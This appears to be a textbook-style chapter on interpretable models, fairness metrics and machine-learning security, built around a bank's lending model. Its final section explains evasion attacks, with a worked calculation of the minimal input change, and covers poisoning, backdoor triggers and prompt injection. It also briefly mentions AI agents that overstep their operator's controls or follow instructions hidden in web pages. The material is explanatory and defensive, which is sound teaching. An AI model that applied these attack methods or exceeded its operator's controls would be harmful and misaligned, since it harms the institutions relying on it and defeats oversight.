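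The Explainable Boosting Machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft describe in *InterpretML*, learns these curves from many small decision trees. The bank's black box also consists of trees, but each of those can combine income, debt and missed payments, while each tree in the Explainable Boosting Machine uses only one input. The program fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, using income alone, and corrects the model very slightly. It then does the same with debt, then with missed payments, and starts again. Because the steps are so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. At the end, the program adds all the income trees together into a single income curve and can then discard the trees.

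Some inputs matter in combination. Debt may be more dangerous at a low income, for example, and separate curves can't express that. The Explainable Boosting Machine can therefore add terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pair of features as a heat map. The model makes a prediction by looking up each term's value and adding the values together. If a bank refuses an applicant, it can list these values as the reasons. Unlike a LIME explanation, this list shows the model's actual calculation.

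Nori and colleagues compared the Explainable Boosting Machine with other methods on five datasets, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In predicting who had a high income, the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.928, XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees) 0.922, and logistic regression 0.907. In detecting credit fraud, XGBoost scored 0.981, logistic regression 0.979, and the Explainable Boosting Machine 0.975. These tests show that the Explainable Boosting Machine is competitive, but they can't establish which method is best, because Nori and colleagues developed it themselves and ran every program on its default settings.

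### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

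Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that relied on this pattern without accounting for the treatment would have recommended sending them home. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew ways to correct a network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what other misleading patterns it might have learned, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could fix that by changing one number.

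Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with terms for pairs of variables on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again, but an expert could delete or redraw the model's curve for asthma. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

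A test on held-out patients would not have exposed the rule, because those patients had received the same intensive care. Correcting the model might even lower its test score. Reading the model exposed the problem, but only because the readers knew how hospitals treat asthma. A post-hoc method might also have found the pattern in the neural network if someone had thought to ask about asthma. With the additive model, readers have the advantage of seeing all 56 terms, including ones that nobody suspected.

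### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions has five premises:

1. People need to find a model's mistakes and to combine its output with facts it lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, for example, and a judge who can't read the model may not know this.
2. An explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, it would be a readable model that could replace the black box. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and users don't know which those are.
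3. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.
4. For tables of data with meaningful inputs, there is usually an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box.
5. Building it takes more skill and computing time, but in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more.

She suggests a rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

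Complexity also leads to clerical errors, which supports the first premise. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. The second premise works against methods that approximate the whole model, but it is weaker against counterfactuals. A counterfactual makes only one claim about one applicant, which the bank can check, and that claim is incomplete but not false. Rudin replies that counterfactuals still leave people unable to weigh facts from outside the database, which is the first premise again. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which is also the easiest to test. If readable models were much less accurate, a bank could reasonably answer that its black box makes fewer mistakes.

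### Why a simple model might be accurate enough

Rudin's theoretical reason for the fourth premise involves the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it as

R(ε) = { f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε }

where F is the kind of model under consideration, obj is the quantity that training minimises, f̂ is the best model, and ε is the tolerance, typically a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy. If the four-leaf tree with a score of 0.22 is the best tree, then with a tolerance of 0.01 the eight-leaf tree with 0.23 is just inside the set.

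Loan records are finite and noisy, so the set can contain many different models. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes some models that a simpler one can closely imitate, in which case the simpler model also belongs to the set. Random forests, neural networks and other very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data, which she takes as a sign that such sets are large.

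This makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Whether a simple model counts as accurate enough also depends on how good the best model is. Rudin measures the tolerance against the accuracy of boosted trees. If a new kind of model does much better than boosted trees, a scorecard that used to be within 1% of the best may no longer be.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

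Early evidence from credit scoring supported Rudin's argument. In 2018, FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well on the data, and an additive model won a prize. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a later test in which the Explainable Boosting Machine performed comparably to XGBoost.

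Results from other fields vary widely. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with readable models on seven datasets, using the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the cases in each class and raises few false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224, a decision tree 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638, while XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable, scored 0.634. The loss in performance can therefore be negligible or large, depending on the data and on which readable model the bank tries. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than black boxes.

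No readable method is the obvious first choice for lending. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repaid and defaulted, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset, and the properties of the data didn't help predict which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several. Methods that explicitly search for small models also took considerably longer to train.

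The strongest new competitors are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train once, often on millions of artificial tables. For example, a bank can give the network records of its past loans together with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets, that these models were already the best on small tables.

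They have improved quickly since then. TabArena uses chess-style ratings, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1000 points. A method with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported a rating of 1,676 for its foundation model, which ranked only 11th of 99 entries. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports 1,904 for a model in fourth place, 94 points behind LimiX-2-1016, which at about 1,998 should beat the default random forest more than 99% of the time.

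That is a serious challenge to the fourth premise, but the ratings count wins and ignore their size. A model that is better by a thousandth on every dataset gets the same rating as one that is better by a tenth. The random forest isn't interpretable either, so these gaps don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. TabArena also leaves out data in which time matters, as it does for a bank, which lends to future applicants in an economy that may have changed.

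Readable models also help people find errors in the data, an advantage that fixed benchmarks don't measure. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any given version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the results and correcting errors in the records. Caruana and colleagues similarly found that 91% of their pneumonia patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured".

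The evidence supports a weaker premise than Rudin's. On many tabular datasets, including some credit data, a good readable model loses little or no accuracy compared with a black box. This doesn't hold everywhere, and foundation models have made it less safe to assume. The bank can settle the question for its own loans by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. Even a small gap may matter, since one extra percentage point of error on 100,000 applications means 1,000 more wrong decisions.

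Foundation models may also make readable models easier to build. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, that produces the curves of an additive model from a table in a single pass. A bank would then use the curves without needing to read the network that produced them.

### Objections to the argument

Companies have a financial reason to keep their models secret, since they can sell access to a hidden model but few people would pay for a three-line rule list. Rudin sees policy as the only solution to this problem. Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. She answers that a well-designed credit score should improve only when the person becomes more creditworthy. That works for inputs like paying bills on time, but other inputs are only signs of creditworthiness. For example, a person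 can improve their debt ratio just by getting a higher credit limit. A bank might therefore have to give up some accuracy to make its published model hard to game.

Another defence is that good results matter more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rely on treatments whose workings nobody understands, and that careful testing can justify this. The asthma case shows a weakness in this argument, because the test data contained the same distortion as the training data. A trial on real patients could have revealed the error, but it would have put them at risk. Banks face a similar problem because they only learn whether people repay if they lend to them. If a model wrongly refuses a whole class of applicants, the bank may never get the data that would reveal the mistake.

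*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) argues against treating interpretability and explainability as substitutes. Reading a model doesn't reveal which training examples shaped it most or what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. In Leblanc's example, Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets look completely different when plotted but produce almost the same straight-line model, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from. Post-hoc methods can supply some of the missing information, and they work better on readable models because there is less to approximate and people can check the explanation against the model. This is a position paper without experiments, but its practical advice is sound. A bank with a readable formula should still calculate what would have led to approval for each refused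 applicant. This is compatible with most of Rudin's argument, since she objects to black boxes that depend on explanations.

A more troubling objection is that people may not make good use of a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using several preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. As expected, people who saw a two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers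 suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the result may not carry over to trained loan officers. It still counts against the assumption in Rudin's first premise that people who can read a model will catch its errors. In the pneumonia project, experts studied the model before anyone used it and had time to question each part. A loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the apartment buyers. The bank therefore has more reason to expect a readable model to help the people who approve the model for use than the staff who review single decisions, and it should test separately whether it helps those staff.

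### Language models with readable circuits

Scorecards and additive models don't work for language models, which take in long passages of text and can have billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead limited the number of connections between neurons. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to many others. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had just a few connections, which a person could hope to trace.

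Researchers trained small models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar overall ability.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another registers which type it is. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Across the tasks, models still performed well when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performed badly when they disabled the circuit itself.

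Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict failures. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary networks of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. At a fixed size, removing more connections makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models do better on both counts, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Each of the three circuits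 they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen the three tasks because they looked simple.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, which was not true of ordinary networks. But if Cammarata is right that the neurons of ordinary networks are already understandable, researchers may be able to get much of the benefit of sparsity without its drawbacks.

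Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to choose the other mark. This could make sparse models useful for studying systems that are too expensive to rebuild in readable form. But the sparse model is then a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary one, so researchers have to establish its fidelity as they would for any other post-hoc explanation.

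## Measuring fairness between groups

The bank also has to check whether its model treats groups of applicants equally, which means counting decisions and repayments by group. Researchers call this goal group fairness, which means that a chosen statistic of the model's decisions or errors is equal between groups. Chomiak and Miktus (2021), in *Harnessing value from data science in business*, point to a tutorial with 21 definitions of fairness, but three are enough to understand most arguments about lending.

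### Three definitions

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means that the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds compares only people who would turn out the same way. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as

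P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires a bank to approve the same share of borrowers who would repay (y = 1) in each group. This share is the true-positive rate. The bank must also approve the same share of those who would default (y = 0) in each group, which is the false-positive rate. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true-positive rates.

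Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks at what happens afterwards. Among the people the bank approves, the same share of each group must repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 in the first group and 500 in the second would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

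| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 100 |
| Approved in total | 760 | 550 |
| Share of approved who repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

Equalized odds holds, and the other two criteria fail. Members of group B could complain that the bank approves only 55% of them, compared with 76% of group A. The bank's risk managers could reply that borrowers in group B default more than three times as often, so the threshold for that group is too lenient.

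Demographic parity is an odd requirement for a lender if the repayment figures are right, because even a perfect model would fail it by approving 800 people in one group and 500 in the other. Hardt and colleagues add that a bank could meet the requirement by choosing applicants carefully in group A and approving unqualified people in group B until the percentages match. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity better suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

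The criteria also differ in what the bank has to know to check them. It can check demographic parity on the day it makes its decisions, and predictive parity once borrowers have repaid or defaulted. For equalized odds, it has to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them anyway.

### The four-fifths rule

In practice, few people insist on exactly equal approval rates. A common test comes from US hiring guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The bank's ratio is 0.55 / 0.76 = 0.72, which is below 0.8, so it would fail this test.

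Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* objects to developers treating the four-fifths rule as a legal test. The rule was meant as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. US courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. They more often ask whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance.

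The ratio doesn't account for sample size. In Raghavan and Kim's example, two firms each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and the other has ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead.

A ratio of approval rates can hide a large gap in refusals. A bank that approves 99% of group A and 80% of group B has a ratio of 0.81, which passes a threshold of 0.8, although the bank refuses members of group B twenty times as often.

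On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Liability for disparate impact in employment remains. The National Law Review had earlier reported the EEOC's position that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Fairness software will probably keep the four-fifths ratio as a convenient statistic, but developers now have even less reason to treat it as proof of compliance.

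### Why the definitions conflict

The bank might hope to find a better model that meets all three criteria. Arithmetic rules this out in almost every realistic case.

Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay, and let TPR and FPR be the true-positive and false-positive rates. The number of approved applicants who repay for each one who defaults is then

p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

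For group A this is 4 × 4.5 = 18, and for group B it is 1 × 4.5 = 4.5. Equalized odds makes the second fraction the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the first fraction differs, and so does the share of approved applicants who repay. Chouldechova derives the conflict from an equivalent equation. A model that approves some applicants who would repay avoids the conflict only if the base rates are equal or it approves no one who would default.

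Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's approval rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the share of good borrowers in the group, so the two groups' approval rates in this example differ by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With unequal base rates, this gap closes only if the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions on the estimated chances of repayment, before the bank applies a threshold. The first is calibration within groups: of the people in each group to whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% repay. The second is that people who would repay get the same average estimate in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who would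 default.

Call these two averages g and d. Calibration implies that the estimates in a group add up to the number of its members who repay, so

p × g + (1 − p) × d = p

This rearranges to d = p / (1 − p) × (1 − g). In group A, d must equal 4 × (1 − g), and in group B it must equal 1 − g. Both can be true only if g = 1 and d = 0, so the model must predict every case with certainty. Otherwise, the base rates must be equal.

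Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The proof covers any way of assigning the estimates, so the bank would face the same limit if it went back to human loan officers.

The lender can still choose which gap to close, but each choice has a drawback. To raise the repayment rate among approved members of group B to 94.7% while still approving 90% of the group's good borrowers, it would have to approve only 5% of those who would default. That would require a more accurate model for group B, and the approval ratio would fall to 0.625. To approve 760 people in group B, the lender would have to lend to at least 260 who would default.

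### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs bear on a public argument about COMPAS, the proprietary risk tool used in US courts. COMPAS predicts reoffending, so a false positive here is a person rated as higher-risk who is not arrested again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they were scored, and counted medium and high scores as higher-risk.

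| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher-risk, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low-risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In effect, it was asking for equalized odds. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool using predictive parity, the comparison in the last row. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were well calibrated for both groups.

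The two sides largely agreed on the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Chouldechova shows that with base rates that far apart, any tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher-risk" too low, but she found that a large imbalance remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

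The imbalance can cause harm even though some of it was unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives higher-risk defendants a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average gap in penalties between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra penalty of one year in jail, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not have been arrested again. The same error rates would have very different consequences if a higher-risk score led to drug treatment or help finding work instead.

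The base rates are open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. In that case, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how often Black defendants commit crimes.

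### Fairness to individuals, and causes

Group averages can look fine even when the bank treats individual applicants arbitrarily. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants get similar decisions, or similar chances of approval if the bank's procedure involves randomness. The bank therefore needs a measure of how similar two applicants are for the purpose of a loan. Hardt and colleagues note that such a measure is hard to come up with, and choosing one again raises the question of what is fair. For example, two people with equal incomes may not be alike if one supports four relatives.

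Causal fairness concerns whether an applicant's group affected the decision. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) describes a simple test, which is to switch the group recorded on an application and see whether the output changes. The bank's loan formula passes automatically because it has no input for group. But belonging to a group can also affect a person's income and debts, and a full causal analysis requires deciding which of those effects the bank may use.

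Group statistics can't settle that question. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can have different causes but the same joint statistics of groups, decisions and outcomes, and people might reasonably judge one fair and the other unfair. The bank can't distinguish them using its loan records alone and must also make assumptions about causes.

The definitions above apply to a language model that approves or refuses loans, but one that only summarises applications for a loan officer has no approval rate to compare. A tester can instead change the name on an application and compare the two summaries, which applies the switching test to text. Testers can also look for stereotyped associations. Chomiak and Miktus expect that a model trained on Wikipedia would most likely complete "father is to a doctor as mother is to a" with "nurse". Such an answer is evidence of a stereotype in the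 training text, but weak evidence of how the model would describe a particular woman's finances, so a bank should test the model on the task it gives it. The bank also has to decide which differences are wrong, since a question about maternity pay, for instance, may call for different answers to different people.

### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Once the bank has chosen a criterion, it can change the training data, the training itself, or how it turns estimates into decisions. Deleting the column that records each person's group rarely works, because other inputs can reveal the group. For example, a postcode may predict ethnicity well.

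Ignoring group membership can make predictions less fair. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who reads the rating the same way for both sexes will overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Better data can sometimes reduce unfairness between groups. Chomiak and Miktus cite Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial face-analysis programs, whose error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The training sets had too few darker-skinned women. They also cite a case in which hospitals used predicted health spending to decide who needed extra care, although Black patients' spending differed because they had less access to care. Using a better measure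 of health would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A bank that can't get better records can reweight the ones it has. If its past borrowers look like the 2,000 applicants in the example, 65% of them repaid. If repayment had nothing to do with group, 650 people in each group would have repaid. The bank therefore gives each of the 800 who repaid in group A a weight of 650/800, or 0.81, and each of the 500 in group B a weight of 1.3. It gives each defaulter a weight of 1.75 in group A and 0.7 in group B. In the weighted training data, both groups repay 65% of the time.

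This makes sense if past mistreatment produced the recorded difference. If the difference is real, the new model will tend to be too optimistic about group B and too pessimistic about group A. Chomiak and Miktus therefore advise aiming for demographic parity only when there is strong evidence that group membership does not influence the outcome.

**Training.** The bank can also add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

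prediction loss + λ × dependence between predictions and group

A larger λ makes the predictions less dependent on group and usually less accurate. The bank needs to know the group of each past borrower but not of each new applicant. It also needs control over training, which it won't have if it bought the model from a vendor.

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust how the bank uses its output. If a model approved 90% of group A's good borrowers but only 75% of group B's, the bank could lower the threshold for group B until it approved 90% of that group's good borrowers too. This achieves equal opportunity, but the bank also approves more people who will default. Equalized odds may also require measures such as randomly refusing a few applicants in the better-predicted group who would otherwise have got a loan.

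Such refusals are hard to defend to the person refused. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in them, because poor predictions about group B now cost the bank money and so give it a reason to collect better data about that group. The method works even on a black box, but the bank has to know every new applicant's group and apply different rules to each group, which may be unlawful.

All three kinds of intervention need some data on group membership, as does any test of whether they worked, but that data can be hard to get. Baumann and Rumberger point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveals membership of certain protected groups. In the United States, NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026) reports that the EEOC has voted to end this requirement. The agency had used the data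 for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Group data may also contain mistakes. The usual way of adjusting decisions to equalized odds assumes that the data is accurate, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) addresses the case where it isn't.

### Whether fair predictions make a system ethical

H2O.ai puts all of this under the heading "ethical AI", but a bank could meet any of these criteria and still behave badly. It might have trained its model on account records that customers never agreed to share for that purpose, or paid contractors very little to clean the data. A wrongly refused applicant might find nobody with the authority to correct the mistake. If the loans carry ruinous interest, a bank with equal approval rates harms the same share of applicants in each group.

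Some objections concern whether a system should exist at all. Equal error rates in COMPAS would not settle whether a court may keep someone in jail because people with similar records were often arrested again. A team whose only task is to reduce the gap in error rates has few opportunities to raise this question.

The case for a narrow goal is that outsiders can check it and, in some settings, enforce it. An auditor can quickly count approvals by group, but there is no agreed way to measure "respect for applicants". Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law is one of the few existing tools for holding employers to account for automated decisions. The count can also lead to broader questions. Raghavan and Kim explain that in a US employment case, a large enough gap between groups obliges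 the employer to show that its test is job-related and necessary. Even then, the employer can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its needs.

But the bank can't decide which gap to close by counting alone. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the impossibility result makes this hard to ignore. Baumann and Rumberger distinguish two conflicting ideas of equal opportunity. Formal equality gives people with the same relevant qualifications the same chance, so a bank may refuse a loan because of low savings. Substantive equality requires that people with the same talent and ambition can get equally far in life, so it matters *why* group B has lower savings.

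Someone who holds the second view may favour demographic parity, but it isn't obviously right for loans. Of the 760 people in group B whom the bank would have to approve, at least 260 would default, and they might end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Better terms or help with existing debts might do more for the group than a lower threshold.

The narrow goal is worth keeping, but "ethical AI" is a misleading name for it. "Group fairness" describes what the bank has measured. If the bank's policy uses that name, consent, accountability and working conditions can have their own entries, each with someone responsible.

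## Securing a machine-learning system against attack

AI security means protecting a machine-learning system's data, model and outputs from people who try to corrupt, deceive, copy or extract them. A bank can measure a lending model's accuracy and group fairness on past applicants, but most of those applicants were not trying to make the system fail.

A system with a low error rate can still be vulnerable, because an attacker can cause the rare errors deliberately. Suppose the loan model approves one bad application in 10,000. If these errors happen by chance, they cost the bank very little. But someone who discovers what kind of application gets through can submit it repeatedly and tell others.

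### What counts as an attack

If the loan model starts refusing good borrowers because the economy has changed, it has failed by accident. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for NIST, leaves out such failures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It covers incidents in which an agent seriously oversteps its operator's controls although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. An agent that does the same because of instructions hidden in a web page is under attack.

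Attacks that use AI are a separate subject from attacks on AI systems. A draft guide that NIST released in December 2025 distinguishes securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting AI-enabled attacks, while noting that the three overlap. Forging a payslip with an image generator is an AI-enabled attack. If a bank's model reads the forged payslip and approves a loan, the forgery is also an attack on the bank's AI system, and it would be one even if the forger had not used AI.

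Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which they happen, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, while a "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. These terms describe the attacker's knowledge, so someone can mount a black-box attack even on a readable loan formula. In November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition of their report, which focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

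| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control over an input | A correct decision in that case |
| Poisoning | Control over some training data, or over the model | Correct decisions in some or all cases |
| Model extraction | Many queries to the model | The secrecy of the model |
| Membership inference | Queries, and one person's details | The privacy of past borrowers |
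| Prompt injection | Control over text that a language model reads | Reliable output, private data, or control of connected tools |

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the usual laboratory example, changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice make a classifier mislabel it. Someone attacking a lending model would be more likely to change the figures on a loan application.

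For a linear model, anyone who knows the weights can work out how much change is enough. Suppose a model scores applicants on three inputs that have similar ranges:

score = 2a − b + c

An applicant falls 0.4 short of the approval threshold. This distance is the margin. If she can move every input by up to δ, her best choice is to raise a and c by δ and lower b by δ. The score then rises by 2δ + δ + δ = 4δ and reaches the threshold when

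δ = 0.4 / (|2| + |−1| + |1|) = 0.4 / 4 = 0.1

No combination of smaller changes can alter the decision. If the bank checks the value of a against an independent source, she can change only b and c, and each must move by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, which is twice the change she needed before, even though the model is the same.

The same calculation helps explain why models with many inputs are fragile. With a thousand inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and the same margin of 0.4, changing every input by 0.0004 can eliminate the margin. A photograph has far more inputs, so even smaller changes could be enough.

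Attackers have no such shortcut against several hundred decision trees or a neural network, so they have to search. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that rely only on a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find an altered input that fools it, and try that input on the real model. This often works, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

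Three kinds of defence have held up fairly well:

- Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For some inputs, this gives a provable limit on how much change the decision can withstand.
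- Formal verification proves that no small change to a given input can alter the output, but it is too slow for very large models.

Many other defences failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. Both used adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. A defence that stops only known attacks may have held up simply because nobody has yet designed an attack against it.

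Recorded attacks outside the laboratory are much cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images. A bank should probably verify applicants' incomes before spending money on defences against imperceptible changes to a model's inputs.

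### Poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself to change what the model learns. The crudest version makes the model worse for everyone, which the bank would notice in its usual accuracy tests. The bank could easily miss a targeted attack, which changes decisions about a few chosen people, or a backdoor, which changes decisions only when an input contains a particular trigger. A loan model with a backdoor might approve anyone who gives a certain unusual job title but otherwise behave normally.

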